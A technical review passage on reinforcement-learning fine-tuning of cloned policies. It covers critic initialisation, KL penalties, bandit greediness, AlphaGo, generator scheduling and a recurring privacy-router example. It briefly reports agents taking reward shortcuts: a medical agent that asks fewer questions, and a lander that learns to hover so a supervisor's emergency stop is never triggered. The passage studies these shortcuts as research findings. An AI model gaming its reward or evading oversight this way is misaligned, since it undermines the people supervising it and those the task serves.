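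The medical agent could also increase its reward by asking fewer questions. Suppose 7% of patients are high-risk and the agent would otherwise admit each of them after one question. Treating all of them by the best procedure would add 0.07 × 0.66, or 0.046, to the average reward. If the agent had to ask every patient three more questions to find them, the extra questions for the other patients would reduce the average reward by 0.93 × 0.09, or 0.084. The best procedure avoids much of this loss by stopping early with most patients, and its questions also help with moderate-risk ones. But the agent has to learn the whole procedure before it benefits, while asking fewer questions increases its reward immediately.

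In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, fine-tuning made an occasional success reliable. The model draws an image, checks it against the request and tries to repair it if it is wrong. In the first 50 updates, 23% of its attempts to repair a wrong image succeeded, and it repaired 78% of wrong images at least once in 16 attempts. In the second half of the 1,000 updates, these figures were 70% and 97%. The training data included about 1,200 groups that began with a wrong image, and a verifier checked the result of each attempt. The medical agent also had good coverage of emergencies at the start, but it had far less practice with them than this model had with wrong images.

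No one has yet varied these conditions one at a time. Researchers could corrupt the labels for a single type of word problem, make that type 7% of the problems in GRPO, and measure accuracy on it separately. Misra and colleagues' average is a fair summary of their experiment because the corruption affected all kinds of problems. If it had affected only a rare kind, the average could have been similar even if GRPO had repaired none of the damage.

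An average can also hide a growing fault. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes a robot agent that learned from a stronger model's examples and then from rewards for completed tasks. Only 32% of the stronger model's attempts were good enough to use as examples, but the agent's success rate in training rose from 8.4% to 87.7%. From round 21 of reinforcement learning, a growing share of its attempts crashed with runtime errors. The overall success rate kept rising for several rounds, so the problem was visible only in a separate count of each type of failure. Success on held-out tests later fell from 40% to 34%, and reached 84% after the researchers added safeguards against repeated errors.

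The router's clinic mistake is more like the missing emergencies than like wrong arithmetic, because few documents need the address and keeping addresses local works well on the rest. Average quality could therefore rise without any change in how the router handles questions that need the address. A developer who wants to know whether PPO has corrected the mistake needs a test set made up of those questions.

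### Greedy choices in bandit games

Language models have biases even before training on task-specific labels, and fine-tuning can correct some of them too. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used *bandit* games, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between buttons with unknown average payoffs. A greedy agent settles on the best button it has tried so far and may never try a better one. With ten buttons and 50 choices, a Gemma2 model with 2 billion parameters tried only 40% of the buttons on average, and the models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters tried 65%.

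Lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle, at least for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues asked it to compute the *upper confidence bound* (UCB), a standard score for deciding which button to try next:

$$\text{UCB}_t(a)=Q_t(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

Q_t(a) is the average payoff of button a so far, N_t(a) is the number of times the agent has chosen it, and C sets how much weight exploration gets. With C = 0.5, after 20 choices, a button tried twice gets an exploration bonus of 0.61 and one tried seven times gets 0.33. The model identified the button with the highest score in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose that button only 21% of the time and made a greedy choice 58% of the time.

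The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action earned low rewards. Schmied and colleagues attribute this tendency to pretraining, where the model learns to continue patterns in text. They then trained the model on the rewards with a clipped policy gradient. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons it tried had risen by about 12 percentage points. When an action had occurred up to ten times in a row, the share of choices that repeated the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%, but the tendency remained strong when the action had occurred many more times.

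Exploration didn't improve steadily. After 10,000 updates, the model was trying fewer buttons than before training, so a shorter experiment would have found that training reduced exploration. An extra reward of 1 for each new button it tried raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Cloning also worked, and a model that imitated UCB's choices came close to UCB's own results. UCB is a simple algorithm, but its choices are excellent training examples in this game, so the clone had little left to correct.

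*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found less reassuring changes in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both cloning and PPO brought average results close to those of UCB, but the gains often came from more skilful greedy play. The trained models were more likely than the originals to abandon the best button early and never return to it. Some did better than UCB after training with a reward of 1 for matching UCB's choice and 0 otherwise. Since that reward never favoured departing from UCB, their advantage came from imperfect copying. They sometimes gave up on a button after a few poor payoffs, which helped on average but occasionally led to very poor results.

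Both groups used games of 50 choices, which limits how much exploration can help. With 20 buttons, Schmied and colleagues' larger models did better than UCB, and the researchers attribute this to the short game. Trying every button once would use 40% of the choices. Whether greed counts as a bias therefore depends partly on how long the agent has to use what it learns.

### Generalization lost during the supervised stage

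Cloning can also damage abilities the model already had or had just acquired. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test of generalization.

For an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of the supervised stage and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. The model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, so it probably improved in arithmetic between the two checkpoints. A developer who watched only the loss on the training game would have seen no reason to stop training at checkpoint 140.

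Jin and colleagues then ran PPO from different checkpoints. This restored some of the lost accuracy, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model succeeded at the training game roughly 40% to 80% of the time. They attribute this range to PPO needing a mix of successes and failures. PPO also rarely raised the model above its earlier peak.

They found a similar pattern when they trained two Qwen models on worked mathematics solutions and then used DAPO, a relative of GRPO, to train them on mathematics problems. The table gives the models' average scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics.

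| Model | Best supervised checkpoint | End of supervised stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

Reinforcement learning recovered about 85% of the loss in the larger model and 36% in the smaller one. The scores in the first column are somewhat inflated because Jin and colleagues chose that checkpoint using scores on the same kind of test, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the peak.

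The difference in loss functions may partly explain the recovery. Many card hands have several correct solutions, but cross-entropy raises the probability of only the labeled one, which lowers the probability of the others. In reinforcement learning, any solution that reaches 24 earns the reward. The recovery from wrong arithmetic was similar, in that training on the reward also restored useful solutions that the labels had made less likely. Stopping the supervised stage earlier might preserve these solutions, if the developer has a suitable test for choosing the checkpoint.

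### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The question of what to keep from imitation is older than language-model agents. AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, began with a network that imitated human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained this network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time.

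They then copied the network and improved the copy with a policy gradient. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received a reward of 1 for winning or −1 for losing at the end of each game. This changed the objective from predicting a human's move to winning. The new network beat the imitator in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program, while the best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11%.

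In matches, AlphaGo combined its networks with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move. For each candidate move, the search adds a bonus to the estimated value:

$$u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

P(s, a) is the probability that a policy network gives to move a in state s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried that move. A move with a probability of 0.001 starts with the same bonus as a move with a probability of 0.2 that the search has tried 199 times. The search may therefore miss a good move if the network gives it a very low probability.

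AlphaGo took its move probabilities from the human-imitating network, which worked better for this purpose than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. To judge who was likely to win from a position, however, AlphaGo used a value network trained on the self-play policy's games, which worked better than one based on the imitator.

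Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained one network to output both move probabilities p and a predicted winner v. At each move of a self-play game, the search ran 1,600 simulations and returned improved move probabilities π. The network then learned from the loss

$$(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

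where z is the actual result and the last term discourages large weights. The middle term is a cloning loss, but the labeller is the program's own search. A better network makes the search better, which in turn supplies better labels for the network.

Starting from random play could work because self-play avoids much of the sparse-reward problem. One player wins even when both play badly, so every game supplies a useful reward. The search also gives the network a target for each move, so it doesn't have to learn the whole sequence from the final result. A router has no opponent, so when it fails on a document, there is no successful attempt to learn from.

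After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered well-known corner sequences and later preferred new variations. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Imitation could have taught it this kind of basic knowledge with little training.

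DeepMind (2017), which built both systems, said AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The matches are only partial evidence for this, because the new program also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games.

The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program became the stronger player within 24 hours. This compares imitation alone with self-play alone, so it doesn't test a warm start. AlphaGo Master allows a closer comparison because it used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and hand-designed input features. A larger AlphaGo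 Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. The difference can't be attributed to the human games alone, because Master also had the hand-designed features.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how DeepMind extended the approach beyond Go. Its program, AlphaZero, started from random play and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. All three games have exact rules that a computer can simulate with little computation, so AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed.

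## How fine-tuning can destroy a useful starting policy

A router's agreement with the privacy rule falls both when it loses a bias, by starting to send out addresses on clinic questions, and when it loses competence, by starting to send them out at random. A developer therefore can't tell from agreement with the labels which has happened. The medical agent that stopped questioning patients carefully lost its competence gradually, and mainly with high-risk patients. A policy can also lose nearly all its competence as soon as reinforcement learning begins, even if the clone was excellent.

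### A critic that nobody has trained

Sudden collapse is a particular risk when the policy learns directly from a critic. In PPO, the critic V(s) scores only states, and the rewards from actual attempts still largely determine which actions become more likely. Many robotics methods instead train a critic Q(s, a) that scores individual actions, and adjust the policy to favour actions with high scores. This uses data efficiently because the policy can learn from any recorded step, but it relies on the critic to rank actions correctly.

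Cloning trains the policy and leaves the critic with random weights. The damage then develops as follows:

1. The critic scores actions arbitrarily. Suppose the clone moves a gripper towards a cup, and the critic happens to give this a score of 0.03 and moving away a score of 0.05.
2. The policy shifts towards moving away. The difference in scores means nothing, but the policy has no other guide.
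3. The critic adjusts each score towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward for the step, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a′ the policy's action there. With a sparse reward, r is almost always 0, so most of these targets consist of the critic's own random scores.
4. The altered policy makes new attempts, and few of them reach the cup. Without successes, the critic can't correct its ranking, and the agent faces the same problem as one that started at random.

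*Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jelley, Devlin and colleagues, 2024) uses a row of four states to show how a late reward can make an agent rank its moves wrongly at first. From the second state, moving left gives a reward of −1, while moving right gives −2 but leads to a move that gives +3. If all scores start at zero, one pass through the recorded data scores moving left at −1 and moving right at −2, so the agent prefers the wrong direction. A second pass corrects the order. If the scores instead start at the returns from the recorded attempt, moving right gets +1 and moving left gets 0, so the order is correct immediately.

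Cloned policies for simulated running and hopping robots also deteriorated quickly once reinforcement learning began with an untrained critic. Those tasks give rewards throughout an attempt, so the collapse doesn't require sparse rewards, which mainly make recovery harder.

PPO is less vulnerable to a bad critic. If the advantage is R − V(s), an arbitrary V(s) shifts the advantages of all actions in a state equally, which adds noise but doesn't favour any action on average. But PPO often blends the final reward with the critic's predictions at intermediate steps. With a common blend setting of 0.95, the reward after chunk 20 has a weight of only 0.95^19, or 38%, in the router's advantage at chunk 1, and the critic's predictions supply the rest. GRPO has no critic, so it can't fail in this way.

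### Training the critic first

Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, found that an agent switched from cloning to standard reinforcement learning at first performed worse than the clone and remained unstable. They avoided this drop by training the policy and the critic together on demonstrations, with a loss that combined imitation and value learning.

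*XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a newer and more data-efficient algorithm. It clones a policy from expert demonstrations, then trains the critic on them so that the critic's scores fit the clone before the agent starts to act. During reinforcement learning, half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near the clone. The policy network is also designed to make nearly random choices in unfamiliar states. An ordinary network can strongly favor an arbitrary action there, and the KL penalty would then hold the agent to it.

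They tested XQCfD on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, with ten runs per task. The agents lost little performance when they switched to reinforcement learning. On a task that involves moving a can, the strongest competing methods needed about a million more steps to reach the same level. No other reinforcement learning method they tested succeeded at all on two of the hardest tasks, stacking three blocks and preparing coffee, although XQCfD improved on the clone's success rate at stacking by only about 10%. Where the clone succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, XQCfD had little advantage over an agent that started from random weights and trained on the same demonstrations.

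Some of the competing agents started from a cloned policy but had no demonstrations in their training batches. They lost the cloned behaviour and then consistently failed, as would be expected if a damaged policy can no longer find the reward.

Palenicek and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for random behaviour and kept the rest of the method, including the trained critic. On 6 of the 11 tasks, the agent then lost all its initial performance and never recovered, so a trained critic is evidently not enough protection by itself. The results don't isolate the benefit of training the critic, because they never removed that step alone.

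### What a critic learns from one policy

Training the critic in advance can still leave it unable to rank the available actions. If a clone always moves the gripper in the same direction from a given state, its attempts contain no evidence about other directions. A critic can fit this data perfectly while ignoring the action, so that Q(s, a) becomes roughly V(s), an estimate of how promising the state is.

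*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found signs of this problem on six manipulation tasks. Starting from the same cloned policy, agents with a pretrained critic did about as well as agents with a randomly initialized one, and sometimes worse. Any early lead disappeared during fine-tuning. The critic's scores barely varied between actions when its training data came from a single policy. Even a critic trained on data from a nearly perfect policy ranked actions differently from the critics of agents that had mastered the task through reinforcement learning. Three methods of pushing the critic towards better actions before fine-tuning, without collecting new attempts at the task, didn't help.

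This seems to contradict the account of the random critic, since here a random critic did no lasting harm. The algorithm probably explains much of the difference. It keeps a cloned policy that learns only by imitation, samples eight actions from it, makes small edits to them, and uses the critic to choose among the original and edited versions. A bad critic can therefore only select poor actions that are still close to the clone's behaviour. In the XQCfD comparisons, the critic could move the policy itself any distance from its starting point. But the paper also reports no benefit from a pretrained critic with RLPD, an algorithm without this restriction, so the restriction may not fully explain the difference.

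The proposed remedy is to train several more policies on the same demonstrations, let each attempt the task, and start the critic's training with the pooled attempts. The policies make slightly different choices, so the critic has alternatives to compare. After fine-tuning, performance was on average 26% higher than with ordinary critic pretraining. Using more policies generally helped even when the total number of attempts was held fixed, and five additional policies gave the best result. The extra attempts are a burden on a physical robot, and the experiments cover only algorithms that reuse old data. Like PostBC, the remedy may do little for policies cloned from a perfectly consistent rule.

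A critic may need only brief preparation. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy, gave it a new critic, and trained both on the recorded data for 10,000 updates, which took about 30 seconds. On five groups of simulated tasks, this matched or beat the usual approach of training the critic throughout the offline stage. The largest gain with one algorithm was on a puzzle task, where success rose from below 40% to about 70%. On three other tasks, the two approaches mostly performed similarly. Without the short preparation, fine-tuning could become unstable.

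Li and colleagues argue that a critic trained for a long time on old data becomes too pessimistic, because that data contains many poor attempts. Their results are consistent with those of Palenicek and colleagues if the critic needs a roughly sensible ranking of actions before the policy follows it, and if long training on old data makes that ranking harder to revise.

### Cloning the agent's own attempts

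An imitation loss meant to preserve the starting policy can erase it. Some methods continue cloning during reinforcement learning to keep the policy close to the original data. If the developers have deleted that data, perhaps for privacy reasons, the same loss trains the policy to copy the agent's own recent actions. The agent then becomes less and less likely to try useful behaviours it hasn't used recently.

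*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared continued cloning with freezing the cloned policy while the critic kept learning. In one of its algorithms, the frozen policy proposes actions and the critic picks the best. The table shows how the success rate after a million steps depended on when cloning stopped.

| When cloning stopped | Moving two cubes | Simulated ant playing football |
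|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85% | 71% |
| After 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

Making the cloning term ten times weaker or stronger didn't prevent the collapse. Collecting 25,000 steps with the clone before fine-tuning prevented it, but agents that stopped cloning still performed better. Freezing worked only when the policy could represent several distinct good actions in the same state. Performance still collapsed with a simpler policy that spreads its choices around a single action.

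A frozen policy trained on low-quality data could still perform better once the critic learned to choose the better actions it proposed. But the critic can't choose an action that the policy never proposes, so freezing the policy also preserves the gaps in the clone's coverage.

### Spare generators as insurance

A good policy can deteriorate even when its critic has learned from good examples and every step has a reward. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, studied an agent that schedules 51 generators over 72 hours in a simplified version of the Irish power system. Each hour, the agent decides which generators to run, and a separate program divides the demand among them. The reward is the negative of that hour's cost, so it is neither sparse nor long delayed. The cost includes fuel, start-ups and $12,533 for each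 megawatt-hour of unmet demand.

An exact solver can find nearly optimal schedules, which run 12.9 generators on average. A simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators until their capacity exceeds demand by 10% has fuel and start-up costs 4.1% above the optimum. Agents trained from scratch with PPO or DQN (which learns a value for each action) produced schedules that cost 39% to 64% more than the optimum and ran about twice as many generators as necessary. Changing the reward or the training settings fixed neither problem.

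Pramita and O'Sullivan trace much of the excess to exploration. The policy gives each generator its own probability of running and samples the 51 choices independently. If a schedule needs 13 generators and each has a 10% chance of switching off at random, at least one will be missing in 75% of hours. Losing a generator that supplied 200 megawatts, with nothing to replace it, costs about $2.5 million an hour. A spare generator typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 an hour, so one that costs $2,500 pays for itself if it prevents such a shortage once in 1,000 hours.

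Spare generators therefore make sense during training, when the agent sometimes switches generators off at random. In use, the agent takes the more likely choice for every generator, so the random switch-offs disappear and the spare capacity is mostly wasted.

To test this explanation, Pramita and O'Sullivan fine-tuned a clone of the solver's schedules while randomly reversing some of the clone's decisions. They also simulated the simple rule with the same amount of noise to find how many generators would earn it the highest reward. The last column includes the penalties for unserved demand and surplus power.

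| Decisions reversed at random in training | Best number for the noisy rule | Number after fine-tuning | Total cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7 | 15.0 | 4.5% |
| 2% | 16.9 | 17.2 | 13% |
| 5% | 18.0 | 17.0 | 17% |
| 10% | 22.4 | 17.8 | 33% |
| 20% | 27.8 | 19.1 | 62% |

The noise clearly caused the agent to run more generators. At higher noise levels, the increase was well below the prediction, perhaps partly because small update steps limited how far the policy could move. In another test, agents trained from scratch earned more reward than the simple rule when both acted with similar average noise, although the comparison somewhat favoured the agents.

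Exploration doesn't fully explain the high generator counts. A PPO agent trained from scratch without a bonus for randomness ended with little noise but still ran 26 to 27 generators, where the simulation predicted 18 to 19. DQN agents that started from a clone of the rule went from about 13 generators to about 20 with almost no noise.

### Standard and conservative updates

Pramita and O'Sullivan also fine-tuned clones with PPO under different settings. In the conservative version, they cut the learning rate to a third, reduced the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.1 and removed the bonus for randomness.

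| Policy | Generators running | Fuel and start-up cost above the optimum | Total cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the rule | 13.8 | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| After standard fine-tuning | 23.3 | 30.9% | 74% |
| After standard fine-tuning without the bonus | 16.8 | 8.8% | 20.4% |
| After conservative fine-tuning | 13.8 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Clone of the solver | 12.9 | −0.9% | 253% |
| After conservative fine-tuning | 14.8 | 2.6% | 5.2% |

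Under standard settings, the clone of the rule drifted most of the way to the wasteful schedules of the agents trained from scratch. Its critic had already learned from the rule's returns, so an untrained critic can't explain the drift. Removing only the bonus prevented much of the drift, but the conservative version changed several settings at once, so their separate effects can't be determined. Pramita and O'Sullivan didn't report results for standard fine-tuning from the solver's clone.

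That clone looks cheaper than the optimum only because it left 1.4% of demand unserved. The clones matched 98.9% to 99.6% of their teachers' decisions, but a schedule contains 3,672 decisions, so each still had roughly 15 to 40 errors. Conservative fine-tuning repaired most of the shortages by adding one or two generators. The best result, 2.6% above the optimum, also relied on both a reward that matched the solver's objective and a program that planned generator output four hours ahead.

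Fine-tuning also made the policy's confidence more reliable. Pramita and O'Sullivan sped up the solver by ruling out generators that a policy was nearly certain should stay off. With the fine-tuned policy, the solver ran 3.8 to 8.5 times faster, and its schedules cost on average 0.10% to 0.25% more than the best known ones. At the most cautious setting, the worst schedule cost 1.1% more. When the policy cloned from the solver ruled out the same number of choices, the worst schedule cost 8.9% more.

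All of these results assume perfect forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. With uncertain forecasts, some of the spare capacity would be useful as a reserve.

The router could become too cautious in a similar way. Suppose a query has four private details and the answer needs one of them. Sending only that detail incurs a Privacy-R1 penalty of 0.31. If exploration also sends each of the other three with probability 0.1, sending the useful detail raises the penalty by 0.50 on average, because the penalty is squared and the detail often adds to an accidental leak. If sending it raises the chance of a good answer by 0.4, it would be worth sending in use, when the router no longer explores, but not in training.

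### Restraint protects mistakes too

Smaller updates slow the loss of good behaviour and the correction of bad behaviour by the same factor. In the earlier two-action model, raising the probability of the better action from 1% to 50% takes 108 units of time. By the same equation, if the critic wrongly scores the worse action 1 higher than the better one, a clone that chooses the better action 99% of the time falls to 50% in 108 units. Cutting the step size to a third lengthens both times to 324.

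In experiments by Palenicek and colleagues, a weaker pull towards the clone led to a larger drop in performance at the start of reinforcement learning but allowed more improvement later, particularly when the clone was poor. They used only expert demonstrations, so a policy cloned from a crude rule might need a weaker pull than most of theirs did.

Conservative fine-tuning doesn't preserve all errors equally, because the policy gradient is larger when a mistake loses more reward. This may be why it fixed expensive power shortages but hardly changed how many generators the rule's clone ran. The router's clinic mistake also loses a lot of reward, but it comes up so rarely that small updates could leave it in place throughout training.

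A critic's early errors shrink as it learns, while the advantage of a better action remains. This favours strong restraint at the start and weaker restraint later. Palenicek and colleagues kept the strength constant during each run and suggest varying it in future work.

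## Methods that use a heuristic without keeping its errors

A developer with a crude rule and a sparse reward can clone the rule, or skip cloning and use the rule in reinforcement learning as a guide, a value estimate or a reward. Developers who clone it also have to decide how long to do so, how closely to keep the policy to the clone afterwards, and whether to make the policy try actions that the rule avoids. Most of these choices trade one risk for another.

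### How long to clone

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saved language models at several points during supervised training and trained each saved model further with GRPO. A judge model scored the models' answers to health questions against a rubric of weighted criteria. On held-out questions, longer supervised training led to lower final scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

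They compared this with on-policy distillation (OPD). The student model writes its own answer, and a larger teacher model with access to the rubric gives a probability for every likely next token at each point. The student learns to match those probabilities. Like DAgger, this provides guidance in situations the student gets into, and it also preserves alternatives that a single target token would leave out. The table shows a second judge's scores on held-out health questions.

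| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.602 |
| Supervised stage first | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| Distillation first | 0.632 | 0.673 | 0.634 |

For the Llama model, the ordinary warm start gave worse results than no warm start. Scores measured before reinforcement learning may not reveal such a problem. The supervised and distilled versions of the 3B model had similar scores at that point, but the distilled version improved more during reinforcement learning. Its choices were also more varied, although Wang, Shi and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish why it improved more.

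Distillation requires a capable teacher. A script could label the situations the student encounters, but it would assign a probability of 1 to a single action each time, so distillation would no longer have the benefit of preserving alternatives.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, change how much each label counts instead of how long training lasts. Their loss is

$$L=-\sum_t \pi_{\text{pre}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

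where π_pre is a frozen copy of the model from before the supervised stage. A label that the original model considers unlikely therefore has little effect. A variant, PriFT-mass, either keeps a label at full weight or drops it. It keeps the label if the tokens no more likely than it, including the label itself, hold at least half of the original model's probability.

An older method, DFT, takes its weights from the model being trained. Labels that the model already favours become more likely and gain still more weight, which narrows the model's behaviour. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average scores (%) on five mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

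| Supervised method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 23.2 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| PriFT | 36.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 |

PriFT produced the best final accuracy, both here and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Ordinary cloning had the lowest pass@16 before reinforcement learning but tied for the highest afterward, so neither accuracy nor pass@16 at the start of reinforcement learning predicted how the methods finally ranked.

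PriFT preserves the original model's knowledge, but it may ignore labels that would have taught the model something new. With only two actions, PriFT-mass would drop every label to which the original model gives a probability below one half. A router trained this way could still send out the address on the clinic question if the original model favored that action, but it couldn't learn any correction from the rule. The weighted version only slows cloning down. If the original model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.3, the clone takes about three times as long to become as certain of that label as it would with unweighted cloning. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues leave tasks that pretraining supports poorly to future work.

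### Which checkpoint to fine-tune

Developers often start reinforcement learning from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the highest average success. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports two better predictors of a language model's performance after reinforcement learning: pass@64 and the loss on held-out examples. When the researchers compared different training settings on one dataset, the ranking by each predictor had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the ranking of the final results.

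Held-out loss is a questionable way to judge a clone of a crude rule, because it falls as the clone becomes more confident in repeating the rule's mistakes. Pass@k doesn't have this weakness because it depends on the reward.

In robotics, *Beyond Validation Loss* reports that pass@k for large k peaked early in cloning and then declined, while average success was still rising or had levelled off. The policy was becoming more reliable from starting positions it could already handle but losing its occasional successes from harder ones.

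The researchers compared an earlier checkpoint with the final one, which had similar average success but lower pass@k. They ran both for the same number of attempts, then trained a new policy for each on the original demonstrations plus that checkpoint's successful attempts. On a threading task, the policy based on the earlier checkpoint succeeded 37.1% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the other. On a task that involved clearing away a mug, the success rates were 55.8% and 50.2%. Reinforcement learning also worked better from the earlier checkpoint.

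Measuring pass@k on a physical robot takes too many attempts, so they selected the earlier checkpoint using the spread of its errors on held-out demonstrations. The smallest errors indicate coverage, and the typical errors indicate reliability. This works if the demonstrator is good. If the demonstrator were the privacy rule, the same criterion would count every useful exception to the rule as an error.

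Even pass@k didn't rank all checkpoints correctly. When a much earlier checkpoint had better coverage but lower average success, which one did better after fine-tuning depended on the task and the length of fine-tuning. On some tasks, the earlier checkpoint overtook the selected one only after a long run. Coverage is therefore most useful for choosing between checkpoints with similar average success. A router's developer would also need to measure coverage separately on documents that need an exception, since overall pass@k could be high even if every attempt on these documents failed.

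### How strongly to hold the policy to its start

A KL penalty has an exact effect on where training ends. In a situation with rewards r(a) and starting probabilities π_0(a), training with a penalty of weight β maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each π(a) has the same value for every action. That derivative is r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_0(a)) − β. Setting it to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

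$$\pi_\beta(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a')\,e^{r(a')/\beta}}$$

With two actions, training under the penalty can therefore multiply the starting odds of the better action by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is its reward advantage. The table shows the better action's final probability when Δ = 1.

| Starting probability | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 94% | 99.96% |
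| 1% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a smaller advantage of Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, an action that starts at 1% probability ends at only 2.7%. These figures assume perfect optimization. Lowering β changes the policy that training would ideally reach, but it doesn't make the policy sample a rare action within the available attempts.

A KL penalty towards an earlier policy preserves that policy's relative odds between two actions that earn the same reward, however small the penalty's weight β is. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, prove a version of this for agents whose only feedback is an emergency stop. In one of their tasks, the supervisor stops a simulated lander if it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid this by landing gently or by staying in the air. An agent trained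 only to avoid stops learned to stay in the air, whereas one trained with the KL penalty learned to land. Even as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the agent's choice between behaviours that never trigger a stop still depends on the earlier policy. The penalty preserves useful knowledge that the feedback doesn't provide, but it would also preserve an undetected bias.

Developers can also choose a reference other than the clone. Suppose the original language model sends out the address 30% of the time and the clone 1%. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, a penalty towards the original model would allow a final probability of 76%, compared with 6.9% for a penalty towards the clone. Training would still start from the clone, so it would initially sample the exception only 1% of the time, and the penalty would no longer preserve the good habits the clone learned from the rule.

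A fading imitation loss, like the one in the OASIS navigation system, pulls the policy towards the rule's labels instead of towards the clone. Suppose there are two actions and the rule always picks the worse one. If p is the probability of the better action and the imitation loss is a cross-entropy with weight w, training maximises p + w log(1 − p), where the first term is the expected reward. The maximum is at p = 1 − w if w is below 1, and at p = 0 otherwise. At w = 0.15, the optimal p is 85% wherever the policy starts, and it approaches 100% as the loss fades.

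But while w is above 1, every update makes the better action rarer. A fading imitation loss can therefore make that action so rare early in training that too little time is left for it to recover. A KL penalty that starts strong and fades would avoid this, because a very large β keeps the action's probability near its starting 1%.

*From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026) relaxes the restraint according to evidence instead of time. The method stops cloning early to preserve variety, then freezes the clone. A small network learns to correct the clone's movements, and a penalty keeps the corrections small. The method drops this penalty in a given state only if the critic rates the corrected movement at least as highly as the original and its rating is slightly below the return the robot has actually obtained. The second condition protects against an overoptimistic critic. The method also gradually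 reduces the share of demonstrations in the training data, though using fewer or none made little difference to the final result.

This preserves the clone's behavior wherever there is no evidence against it, including in rare cases where the clone is wrong but the agent hasn't yet found anything better. Small corrections also work better for a gripper that closes slightly too early than for a router that has to switch from "local" to "remote".

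### How to widen what the policy tries

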